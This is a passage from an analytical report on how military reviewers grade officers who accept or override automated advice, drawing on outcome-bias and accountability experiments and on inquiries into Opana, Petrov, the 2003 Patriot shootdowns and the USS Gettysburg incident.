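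A second study, with 1,423 people, found smaller differences in the same direction, which were no longer statistically significant. Ozer and colleagues concluded that agreeing with an algorithm doesn't shield officials from blame and that overriding one doesn't necessarily increase it.

The experiments would probably have detected a large difference in blame between overriding the machine and following it. With nearly 400 people reading each version in the first study, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The test could have missed a smaller penalty for overriding, but that penalty would be small compared with outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues found a gap of 1.1 standard deviations between ratings of a physician after a success and after a death. An officer's grade may therefore depend much less on whether they followed the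 machine than on whether the convoy arrived.

Participants in the second study also disagreed with each other, which the averages don't show. The more they trusted experts, the more they blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm. Those with the most trust assigned about 33 percent more blame than those with the least, who seem to have thought the override was justified. Only the most trusting, a minority, blamed the overriding judge more than a judge who had decided alone. A headquarters that has spent months telling its officers how good a new tool is may fill its review panels with similarly trusting people.

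Agreeing with the algorithm irritated participants for a different reason. Many thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, and one wrote of judges that "they hold the office". In a statistical analysis, that opinion accounted for about two-thirds of the extra blame for agreeing, although the researchers caution that this estimate isn't very robust.

### The choices that nobody has graded

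In the judge and radiologist experiments, the person who overrode the machine ignored a warning, and someone died or went undiagnosed. On the night of the report, the watch officer instead overrides the tool's assessment that the road is safe, and if the officer is wrong, the usual result is a late convoy. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not study the corresponding error by a judge, jailing someone unnecessarily, because nobody can know whether that person would have offended if released.

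| Choice | Result | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | Good | Leib and colleagues: the least punishment (1.7 points) |
| Followed the advice | Bad | Ozer and colleagues: at most slightly more blame than for deciding alone. Bernstein and colleagues: no clear difference from working without AI. Leib and colleagues: less punishment than after no advice (4.3 points against 5.4) |
| Overrode the advice | Good | theHRDIRECTOR: lower bonuses, by an unstated amount. Leib and colleagues: slightly more punishment than for following good advice (2.2 points against 1.7) |
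| Ignored a warning | Bad | Ozer and colleagues: about the same blame as for agreeing. Bernstein and colleagues: jurors sided with the patient more often |
| Distrusted an all-clear, with good reason | Needless delay (a sound override) | Empty |
| Accepted an all-clear despite evidence of danger | No harm (a lucky acceptance) | Empty |

Tobia's experiment is hard to place in the table because its effect depended both on whether the AI recommended standard care and on what the doctor did. The study by Leib's team also differs from the others because each choice led to a certain outcome.

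The two empty rows are the cases that outcome grading gets most wrong. To fill them, an experiment would have to tell graders what the decision-maker knew, and none of these experiments appears to have varied that. They compare the reactions of graders who had little means of judging whether the choice was sound. A grader who knew about the report might consider the delay sensible, or might still resent it. The experiments with bad results can't settle this, because people react much more strongly to a death than to late fuel.

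### Why the findings disagree

Much of the conflict arises because graders applied different norms. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, asked 628 people across three studies to judge harmful outcomes to which a human and a machine had each contributed, in driving, medicine and military operations. Participants placed more blame on the one that broke a norm than on the one that kept a norm, whether the norm-breaker was the human or the machine. The humans and machines in these stories acted independently, so the studies did not test accepting or overriding advice. They do suggest that graders care more about the rule a person breaks than about a machine's involvement.

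Leib's evaluators could treat advice to share as a reminder of what a decent person does, and Tobia's participants could refer to the standard dose. Judges are expected to use their own judgment, so agreeing with an algorithm can look like a failure to do the job. Kremer's managers apparently expected people to follow the algorithm, and paid accordingly. An armed force's orders can influence what conduct is expected. If a standing order requires the watch officer to follow the tool's route unless a superior approves another, an override without that approval breaks the order even when it is sound. If the order instead requires the officer to weigh the latest reports before deciding, the officer breaks it by accepting the route without thinking.

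Meier and colleagues also found that blaming one party reduced blame for the other, whereas Ozer's participants blamed the algorithm without excusing the judge, probably because the judge had the final say. The watch officer also has the final say, so a finding that the tool was defective probably wouldn't reduce the officer's blame much.

Graders in these studies also had different amounts of information about the machine. Ozer's participants read that computer scientists and criminal justice experts had designed the algorithm, but the descriptions of its advice gave no error rate. They had to rely on their general opinion of experts, which may be why that opinion mattered so much. Bernstein's jurors reacted to error rates when they had them. But a single accuracy figure could easily mislead a reviewer of the convoy decision. A reviewer told only that the tool is right on 92.5 percent of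 nights overall would think overriding it was a mistake, although it is right on only 70 percent of nights with a report.

Payments and blame may also measure different things. A manager who pays less for an override may be trying to influence the next decision, like the employer in Holmstrom's model, who penalises a bad result without believing that the worker did anything wrong. If the algorithm usually does better than the staff, paying for compliance can seem sensible even when it is unfair to someone who was right to override it. Ozer's participants only assigned blame, which had no consequences for the judge and no detectable effect on whether they would vote for the judge. In Leib's experiment the evaluators paid to punish, but they were punishing selfishness as well as defiance.

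A force would need to know whether its graders were penalising an officer's choice or its result, because a fitness report both judges past decisions and influences later ones. *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025) used a design that could help. Agents made a risky investment and could rely on an algorithm, and principals rewarded or penalised them either before or after the outcome was known. Comparing the two versions would separate a penalty for the choice from a penalty for the result. The agents relied on the algorithm equally in both versions, but this does not show how the principals judged them.

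### Serving officers as judges

None of these experiments had serving officers judge an override of AI advice. The judges were members of the public, mock jurors and laboratory managers. Meier's participants read military stories, but the stories did not involve advice. The closest evidence from officers comes from Lipshitz's work with the Israel Defense Forces, where the choice was whether to obey a commander.

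Officers could judge an override more or less harshly than the public does. They know how often reports conflict, and may sympathise with someone who distrusted the machine's advice. But they also work in an institution that teaches people to carry out instructions, and some may treat the advice as coming from the headquarters that issued the tool. The experiment on judges suggests that officers' views would depend on how much each of them trusted the source of the advice.

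A force could test this by writing eight versions of the convoy case, in which the officer accepts or overrides the tool, a report has or hasn't come in, and the tool turns out right or wrong. Every version would show graders the screen and the messages, so they could tell a sound choice from an unsound one. If each grader judged only one version, as reviewers usually do, matching the sensitivity of Ozer's first study would take about 3,100 officers. Having each grader judge several would take far fewer people but would let them compare the versions, as Leib's evaluators could. One compromise is to give each grader two or three versions some weeks apart, mixed in with unrelated cases.

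## How grading by results changes what people do with the advice

Officers learn which choices earn bad grades and adjust. If a watch officer loses marks for a sound override, colleagues will probably hear about it before their next shift. A force that trains hundreds of officers should therefore care more about how its grades affect later decisions than about whether one grade was fair. Critics of grading by results expect officers to accept advice to protect themselves, while defenders expect them to check it more carefully. Experiments give some support to both views.

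### Answering for results or for reasoning

Psychologists distinguish outcome accountability, or answering for the results of one's decisions, from process accountability, or answering for how one reached them. Early laboratory work mostly favoured process accountability. In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared the two by having people judge others' attitudes, a task in which using the information carefully reliably gives better answers. They likened outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but no guidance. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, cite their work as evidence that outcome accountability can reduce complex thinking. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite the same experiments as showing that accountability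 can improve calibration, the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that it makes people think harder only under certain conditions. It works best when people know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that wants accuracy and whose views they don't know. A watch officer whose commander has spent months praising the AI tool already knows the commander's view and may simply agree with it.

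Process accountability also has limits. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people combined several clues into one judgement. Process accountability led to better judgements when each clue counted separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. The convoy decision can be of either kind. It is of the second kind when, for example, a report of suspicious activity may mean little on market day but a great deal on a night when the road is usually empty.

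Chang and colleagues thought that most earlier experiments had been too short and too predictable to settle the matter. They ran a longer one in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test by a given date. They could answer up to 137 questions and revise their answers until each question closed. Everyone had the same 90 minutes of training, and then Chang and colleagues assigned them at random to one of three systems:

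- **Outcome:** only accuracy counted, and forecasters received an accuracy score whenever a question closed.
- **Process:** forecasters received a monthly score for their methods. Half of it came from activity that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and opening news links. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons.
- **Hybrid:** accuracy and method counted equally.

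Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and a 50–50 forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. When they averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The gap between the outcome and process groups was about 0.23 standard deviations.

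The researchers had expected standard methods to help at first and people who were free to experiment to pull ahead later. The outcome group's lead did grow over the tournament, although more clearly within the life of each question than from early questions to late ones. This matters when an enemy is learning to fool the AI, because an officer graded on following last spring's checklist may keep following it after it has stopped working. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) describes the two ways to go wrong in a changing environment as sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them.

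Process accountability did better at spreading knowledge. Forecasters who had to defend their reasoning wrote explanations that helped other people improve their forecasts. In an operations room, explanations like these would help the next watch officer.

The tournament is the best evidence for holding people accountable for results, but it doesn't support grading reliance on the tool by outcome. Chang and colleagues scored the probabilities people stated, not whether they had made the right choice. If the watch officer gives the tool a 70 percent chance of being right, the Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.18 when the tool is right and 0.98 when it is wrong, which averages 0.42 over many such nights. An officer who felt the same doubt but claimed to be 90 percent sure would average 0.50. Officers get the best average by stating the probability they believe, and they can override the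 tool without any penalty. Luck also has much more chance to even out over 137 questions than over a few contested recommendations.

The process score was also rough, because it rewarded clicks and links, the kind of activity an officer could fake in a log. Chang and colleagues concede that a critic could call their version of process accountability unfairly weak.

Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability, and the scores were 0.282 and 0.411. That difference is much larger but harder to interpret. They admit that the two groups were not well matched, and the unaccountable forecasters received neither training nor feedback. Training does not seem to explain the difference, because untrained forecasters who were accountable for their accuracy did just as well as trained ones, but the lack of feedback might. However, *Accounting For The Situational Context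 Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random tasks and sometimes made it worse.

### Accountability and automated aids

Research on cockpits comes closer to the watch officer's problem. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for information. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the automation did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong prompt despite better evidence.

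Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that accountability could reduce both kinds of error. In a simulated flight task, people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This supports letting results count, because accuracy is a result. An earlier experiment with airline pilots, reported by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in *Automation Bias*, was less clear. Making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. Professional pilots may already feel responsible, in which case an experimenter's instruction adds little. Careful pilots may also simply describe themselves as accountable.

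In these flight tasks, people who checked the other instruments could usually find the right answer, so an error was good evidence that they had not checked. But on the night of the report, a watch officer who checks everything and overrides the tool will still look wrong seven times in ten. Holding officers accountable for accuracy could therefore encourage them to look for reports but discourage them from acting on what they find.

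### Tennis officials under electronic review

Tennis offers unusually detailed records of how people change their decisions when a machine can expose their mistakes. In 2006, professional tournaments began letting players challenge line calls. Officials make the first call without seeing the output of Hawk-Eye, a camera system that works out where the ball landed. If a player challenges the call, Hawk-Eye's answer appears on a stadium screen and overrules the officials if they were wrong. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's matches from before the change with 589 from after it. They could check the calls in both periods because Hawk-Eye had already recorded where balls landed in the earlier matches.

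Officials began to call more close balls in. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 percent. For balls up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

Almog and colleagues suggest that officials were avoiding the more embarrassing mistake. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so if Hawk-Eye reverses it, the chair umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players may argue. Reversing a wrong "in" call usually just settles who won the point. On balls near the line, reviews corrected 33.8 percent of wrong "in" calls and only 21.6 percent of wrong "out" calls, so the risk of exposure can't explain why officials shifted towards wrong "in" calls.

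Officials also reacted to single reversals. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, they were more likely to call close balls "in" later in the same match, and after it overturned an "in" call, they were less likely to. The shift was 11.5 points larger after an overturned "out" call than after one that was challenged but upheld, so being corrected seems to have mattered more than the attention a challenge brings.

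The study by Almog and colleagues was not a randomised experiment. When they used only tournaments that appeared in both periods, their estimate of the overall shift fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no sign that officials grew careless because Hawk-Eye would catch their errors. Within 100 mm of the line, the error rate was 1.1 points lower under review, a difference that could be due to chance.

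The worry is that watch officers may avoid the error that gets them into trouble, even when the other error does more harm. Almog and colleagues calculated that if a wrong "in" call that nobody corrects does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, electronic review is worth less than it would have been if the officials had not changed their behaviour. In the convoy example, an ambush is five times as bad as a delay.

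The comparison is imperfect because Hawk-Eye corrects officials rather than advising them, and its reversals are nearly always deserved. A grader who marks down a sound override, by contrast, punishes a good decision. The officer might recognise that and ignore the grade, but an officer who wants a promotion has reason to respond to unfair grades as well as fair ones.

### Trust after a bad result

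Results also change how much people trust the machine. Yang, Schemanske and Searle, in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), had 75 people pick out images they had seen before. In each of 40 trials, participants made a first choice, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice and rated their trust in the aid. Failures moved trust more than successes did. When the aid was wrong, people lost more trust in it if their own final answer was also wrong.

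If an AI tool recommends a road where the enemy is waiting, an officer who overrides it may think a little less of the tool, while one who accepts the advice and loses the convoy may refuse to use it for months. This difference is outcome bias applied to a machine, because the tool made the same mistake in both cases.

Trust also recovers slowly after a failure. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), people rated their trust in an automated driving system at each intersection. Their trust rose gradually while the system worked, dropped sharply after they saw it fail, and then recovered gradually if it made no further mistakes.

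Officers may also blame the wrong thing. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people each commanded a carrier group in a naval game, with five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI recommended how many aircraft to send on defence and another how many to send on attack. Players decided once a minute for up to seven minutes, and the effects of a decision often appeared only several moves later.

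Players could improve their scores most by sending defenders out late and a few at a time, while the timing of the attack mattered much less. Yet after losing a game, players often kept the same defence and attacked later in the next one. After a good game, they were more likely to keep the same attack timing. Parakh and Feigh think players connected losing with too little defence, and held back aircraft without changing how they defended.

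The sample is small, at six games per player, and the difficulty changed from game to game. A low score therefore partly reflected a harder opponent, and the player may have had little to correct. An officer faces a similar problem after an ambush and has to guess whether the cause was the tool, an old map, a report that never reached the operations room or a clever enemy. Grading by the result penalizes the officer for the choice to accept or override, which encourages the officer to blame that choice whether or not it was the cause.

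### Sharing the blame

Some officers may follow advice they doubt because it gives them somebody to blame. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking*, tested this motive on 143 managers from German-speaking countries. Each manager forecast next year's sales of walking aids after seeing a forecast from either a marketing expert or an AI. The researchers had deliberately made that forecast a bad one. Managers who missed by more than 10 percent would have to write a justification to the board, but in half of the groups they were exempt if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged.

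| Adviser | Average adjustment, no way out | Average adjustment, with a way out |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% |

When the adviser was human, managers with a way out made smaller corrections, and their forecasts were somewhat worse, with an average error of 18.4 percent compared with 17.0 percent for managers without one. When the adviser was an AI, having a way out made no such difference. Managers who felt comfortable dealing with the AI socially seemed readier to hide behind it, correcting its advice by 4.5 percent on average, compared with 6.9 percent for the rest.

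These findings are tentative. The difference between the expert and the AI fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The researchers also removed 82 of 225 managers for failing comprehension questions, and the groups with a way out ended up smaller than the others, so the managers who remained may not have been comparable across groups.

If the result holds, an AI is a poorer scapegoat than a person, which should reassure anyone who fears that officers will use the tool as cover. But the managers had to guess how their superiors would treat an AI's mistake, whereas in an armed force the command sets that policy. If it requires officers to explain every override but never an acceptance, it gives them a way to avoid blame by accepting the advice. Aschauer and colleagues cite earlier research by Fildes and Goodwin in which forecasters who had to write down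 reasons for changing a forecast made fewer and smaller changes. Requiring a reason only for overrides would probably have the same effect, even if nobody graded the reasons. Requiring a sentence on acceptances as well would remove the difference, though officers would have to type more.

Officers graded only by results may also conclude that their commanders distrust them. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review chapter, describes how people in political arguments tend to want no-excuses outcome accountability for those they distrust, and process accountability, which protects people from bad luck, for those they trust. Officers who feel distrusted may take more care to protect themselves than to protect the convoy.

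### Regret and discomfort

People may avoid departing from the norm because they expect to regret it if things go badly. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being a new consultant who had to write a market report. The consultant's colleagues or superior usually either asked a senior analyst for help or used an AI tool. The consultant did the same or the opposite, and the client disliked the report. Participants then rated their regret on a five-point scale.

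Going against the norm raised regret by 0.25 points on average, while using the AI raised it by 0.89. The increase from using AI was about half a point smaller where AI was the norm. Even in an office where everybody used the AI, people who had used it reported more regret (about 3.9) than people who had ignored the custom and asked the analyst (about 3.3). Whether the norm came from colleagues or from the boss made no reliable difference.

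Participants in the experiment blamed technology less than they blamed people, so the AI left them with more of the responsibility. This counts against the idea that regret will push officers to accept whatever the tool recommends. But the alternative in the experiment was a senior analyst who could share the blame, and a watch officer who overrides the tool at night usually has only personal judgement to rely on.

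*AI Advisor or Human Expert?* describes another experiment, in which Stachowicz and Idzikowska gave 212 people three stories about buying a plane ticket, buying a jacket and investing in shares. All ended badly, either because the buyer had followed wrong advice or because the buyer had rejected right advice. Regret was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, but willingness to take the same source's advice again averaged 3.75 out of 5 after rejecting advice that proved right, compared with 1.95 after following advice that proved wrong. Stachowicz and Idzikowska point out that they can't separate the effect of rejecting the advice from the effect of its being right. Much of the difference may be sensible learning about the source. They also did not measure willingness beforehand, so the figures don't show how far it changed.

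Some people go along with a machine because disagreeing feels uncomfortable. *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) reports four studies in which 1,445 online workers classified simple images. A substantial share followed the AI's wrong answers on images that people could classify perfectly without help. Discomfort at disagreeing with the AI explained part of this. Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had serious real-life effects, which suggests that convoy officers would conform less than people sorting pictures. Officers might still conform, particularly on routine nights.

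### One punished override

These findings suggest how a single unfair grade could change how people in an operations room act. For example, a watch officer might override the tool one night after a report of suspicious activity. The convoy arrives late, a patrol finds that the short road was clear, and the commander records an error.

On the next night with a report, the officer remembers this and accepts the tool's advice. Suppose the officer ends up overriding on only half of such nights. Over 100 of them, the officer's record improves because the expected errors fall from 70 to 50, but the decisions are worse because the expected loss rises from 1,400 to 2,200.

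Now suppose that the officer stops looking for reports, because acting on them only causes trouble, and accepts every recommendation. The log then shows only that the tool is right on 92.5 percent of nights, so the decision to stop overriding looks correct. The log no longer contains the reports that would have justified an override.

The officer also stops testing the tool's warnings, so a poor tool can keep its good reputation, as in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model.

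| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The grader marks down a sound override because the road was clear | Outcome bias appears in students, doctors and Israeli officers, but no study has used this case | Likely |
| The officer overrides less afterwards | Almog and colleagues: officials shifted their calls after a public reversal. Stachowicz and Idzikowska: people were readier to reuse a source they had wrongly rejected | Shown in other settings |
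| The officer stops looking for reports | Liel and Zalmanson found conformity on easy tasks, but Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that accountability for accuracy reduced reliance on automation | Inferred, with evidence against it |
| False alarms go unnoticed | De Véricourt and Gurkan's model | Proved in a model, not observed |
| The commander takes the log as proof that the tool deserves trust | None | Inferred |

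The loop also depends on the grader counting errors rather than weighing them by harm. An officer who makes the sound choice every night will, on average, have 45 ambushes and 70 needless delays in 1,000 nights, and none of those 115 bad results is the officer's fault. A commander who counts them gives 70 lessons in favour of accepting and 45 in favour of overriding. A commander who weighs them by harm gives the opposite lesson, because the ambushes total 4,500 in harm and the delays only 1,400. Officers under the second commander might start overriding even on quiet nights, when accepting is sound.

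An ambush can also interrupt the loop, even on a night when there was no report to warn of danger. If trust then collapses as quickly as it did in the experiments, the officer may switch from accepting everything to overriding everything, and a run of needless delays may push the officer back. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call a similar pattern "accountability ping-pong", in which critics blame intelligence agencies for both false alarms and missed threats.

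Nobody seems to have followed officers from the grading of one decision to how they handle later advice. A force could look for this effect in its own logs by comparing how often officers override the system on nights when it issues a report, before and after a colleague is reprimanded. The system would have to record its reports automatically, because an officer who had learned to ignore them would not write them down.

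## How military inquiries have judged reliance on machines

Armed forces rarely publish operations room logs, so most public evidence of how they judge reliance on machines comes from inquiries into a few famous cases. These inquiries show which facts reviewers held against a person and whether that person could have known them in time. They can't show outcome bias the way an experiment can, because nobody repeats the same inquiry with a different outcome.

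Only some of the machines in these cases gave advice. The Soviet warning system and the American Patriot batteries labelled objects as missiles, whereas the radar at Opana and the screens aboard USS Gettysburg showed contacts that people had to interpret. Still, dismissing an alarming contact is close to overriding advice, and trusting a screen that fails to mark an aircraft as friendly is close to accepting it.

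| Choice | Result | Case | What the machine showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Bad | Opana radar, Hawaii, 1941 | A very large group of aircraft coming from the north |
| Override | Good | Stanislav Petrov, Soviet Union, 1983 | Five missiles launched from the United States |
| Accept | Bad | Patriot batteries, Iraq war, 2003 | Missiles, where there were friendly aircraft |
| Accept | Bad | USS Gettysburg, Red Sea, 2024 | Unknown contacts, where there were friendly jets |
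| Accept | Bad | Minab, Iran, 2026 | Reportedly a military facility, where there was a school |
| Accept | Good | No well-known inquiry | |

### The radar contact at Opana

On 7 December 1941, two American privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were operating a mobile radar at Opana, near the northern tip of Oahu. Their shift ended at seven, but their truck to breakfast was late, so they left the set on. At 7:02 they saw the largest echo either had ever seen, about 130 miles out. They telephoned the information centre at Fort Shafter, where almost everyone had already left. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot on his second shift in the post, told them not to worry. The echo was the first wave of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which began less than an hour after they detected it.

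Tyler's reason was that he believed a flight of B-17 bombers was due from California that morning. He had heard a local radio station playing music through the night, and a friend had told him that it did so to guide bombers in. He was right about the bombers, which arrived in the middle of the attack from roughly the same direction as the Japanese aircraft. The radar could not distinguish American aircraft from Japanese ones. The operators thought they were watching more than fifty aircraft, far more than the dozen bombers on their way, but Tyler apparently never heard that estimate.

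The first major inquiry, the Roberts Commission, found in January 1942 that the two commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Kimmel and General Short, had been derelict in their duty. In 1946 a joint committee of Congress softened this to errors of judgement. Investigators found that Tyler had almost no training for his post and nobody supervising him, and the Army did not punish him. The committee put the main blame for the failure to act on the radar contact on Short. He had received a warning on 27 November that war might be close and had not ordered a matching level of alert.

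Those findings rest mostly on what Tyler knew. He didn't know about the November warning, and his explanation for the contact was plausible. But the override rule depends on harm as well as probability. If missing a raid was a thousand times as bad as a needless alert, dismissing the contact was sound only if the chance of an attack was below about 0.1 percent. A lieutenant who thought the country was at peace could honestly have put the chance lower, but not an officer who had read the November warning. The information that would have changed the decision was in Short's headquarters, which is a good reason to blame Short.

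Reviewers could still have asked Tyler why he did not make a one-minute call to the bombers' airfield to find out how many were coming and when. Hindsight makes that question look more obvious than it was. The Opana contact is famous only because it turned out to be an attack. Friendly aircraft routinely flew around Oahu, and no inquiry examined the mornings when a watch officer correctly ignored them.

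### Petrov's blank log

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and no missiles came. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

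Most of what is known about Stanislav Petrov's reasons comes from interviews he gave after the Cold War. He thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. He also knew that the warning system was new and not yet well trusted, and that ground radars showed nothing. He still put the odds that the alarm was real at about fifty-fifty. Hindsight bias usually makes people remember being surer of the outcome than they were, so his recollection of doubt is more believable than a claim of certainty would have been.

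If the warning was as likely to be true as false, Petrov's decision to override the system was sound if a false report of an attack would do more harm than a false reassurance. After a false reassurance, Soviet leaders would have lost several minutes before the ground radars picked up the missiles. A false report might have led them to launch their own. Given those stakes, Petrov's choice looks sound, though a general whose war plans depended on the lost minutes might have disagreed. Petrov said his instructions were to pass the warning on.

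By Petrov's account, the first general to arrive praised him and promised a reward, but the investigators then asked why he had not filled in the operations log. He answered that he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He received a reprimand for the log and no reward for the decision. He believed that honouring him would have meant punishing the system's designers.

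The Soviet military kept its inquiry secret, so only Petrov's side of this is available. If his account is right, his superiors graded his paperwork rather than the result or his reasoning, as critics of process accountability fear. The missing log still mattered, because it would have been the only record of his estimate from that night. A system that automatically recorded the warnings and telephone calls would have preserved much of the evidence without distracting him.

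### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries twice shot down aircraft from their own side. On 23 March a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot's instruments showed that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, and hit it.

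The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the track appeared to be heading for the battery. The crew sent an electronic identification query, received no reply and fired in self-defence. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, the battery was working without its full communications, and the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The board also found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

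This account carefully sets out what the crew knew and places most of the fault before the moment of firing. The crew had one minute to act, a missile was apparently coming at them, and they had been trained to believe the screen, so they had little reason to override the system. The remark about waiting is true, but the crew could not have known that delay would help, and against a real missile it might have killed them.

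A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's overall performance in the war. It reported in 2005 that the system's operation had been largely automatic, that crews were trained to trust it, and that they needed more control. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq friendly aircraft made about 4,000 flights for every enemy missile. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised four false alarms for every real missile, and a crew that believed every missile label would have been wrong four times out of five.

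A single battery could not have done that arithmetic without knowing the software's error rate. The Army could have supplied the rate, or at least warned crews how crowded the sky would be. The task force therefore had good reason, apart from the two shootdowns, to criticise the crews' trust in the system. It also reported that Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so.

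### USS Gettysburg and the two jets

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea as American jets returned from a mission against the Houthis in Yemen. The cruiser fired a missile at each of two F/A-18F Super Hornets approaching the carrier. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit. The second jet's pilot switched on his afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind him, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire on it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

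The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with names, punishments and many conclusions blacked out. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), the jets had appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown" contacts, and the watch team believed they were anti-ship missiles. The ship had two main electronic systems for recognising friendly aircraft, and both had been failing for weeks. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends a coded query that only friendly aircraft can answer, and Link 16 is a data network through which aircraft and ships share their positions. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening, and that investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that the two systems were working. A new watch had just come on and did not know that the IFF system was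 faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025).

How strongly a missing IFF reply indicated a missile depended on how well the IFF system was working. Suppose nine in ten contacts near the carrier were friendly and the rest were missiles, which never reply. If a working system failed to get an answer from only 1 percent of friendly aircraft, a contact that did not reply would be a missile about 92 percent of the time (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01)). If a faulty system failed to get an answer from half, that would fall to about 18 percent (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5)). The screen would look the same in both cases. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* says investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Trusting a missing reply from a faulty system would be the most concrete form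 of that error.

Even an 18 percent chance of a missile might justify firing. If a missile striking a ship was twenty times as bad as shooting down a jet, holding fire would be sound only when the chance of a missile was below about 5 percent. That calculation assumes the captain had to choose at once. Investigators found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. With time to check by radio, or to ask the carrier which aircraft were still in the air, firing at 18 percent would be much harder to defend. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the finding about time, and the published coverage gives little detail about how many seconds the captain thought he had.

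### The "totality of information"

The Navy held that the captain's decision was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him, and neither reasonable nor prudent. This standard refers to information from before the result, so it is much closer to grading what an officer knew than to grading by results. But "available" is ambiguous, because information can be aboard a ship without reaching the captain.

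Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of the same type, gave some examples in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an opinion piece that Station HYPO published before the report. Relying on unnamed sources, he wrote that one operator had received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the ship shut down part of its radar to land a helicopter. Another recognised the jet by its radar emissions, but apparently reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer system. Somebody on the carrier said over the radio that the aircraft was friendly but did not insist. If Eyer is right, the captain had none of this information.

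A reviewer who puts these pieces together sees the situation more clearly than anyone did that night. The list is also a product of hindsight, because investigators who know the contact was a friendly jet will search for every sign that it was friendly. Other signs pointed to a missile. The Houthis had responded earlier than expected to that day's strikes, and the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones around the same time, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Watchstanders also believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. To their credit, the investigators recorded several of the circumstances that misled the crew.

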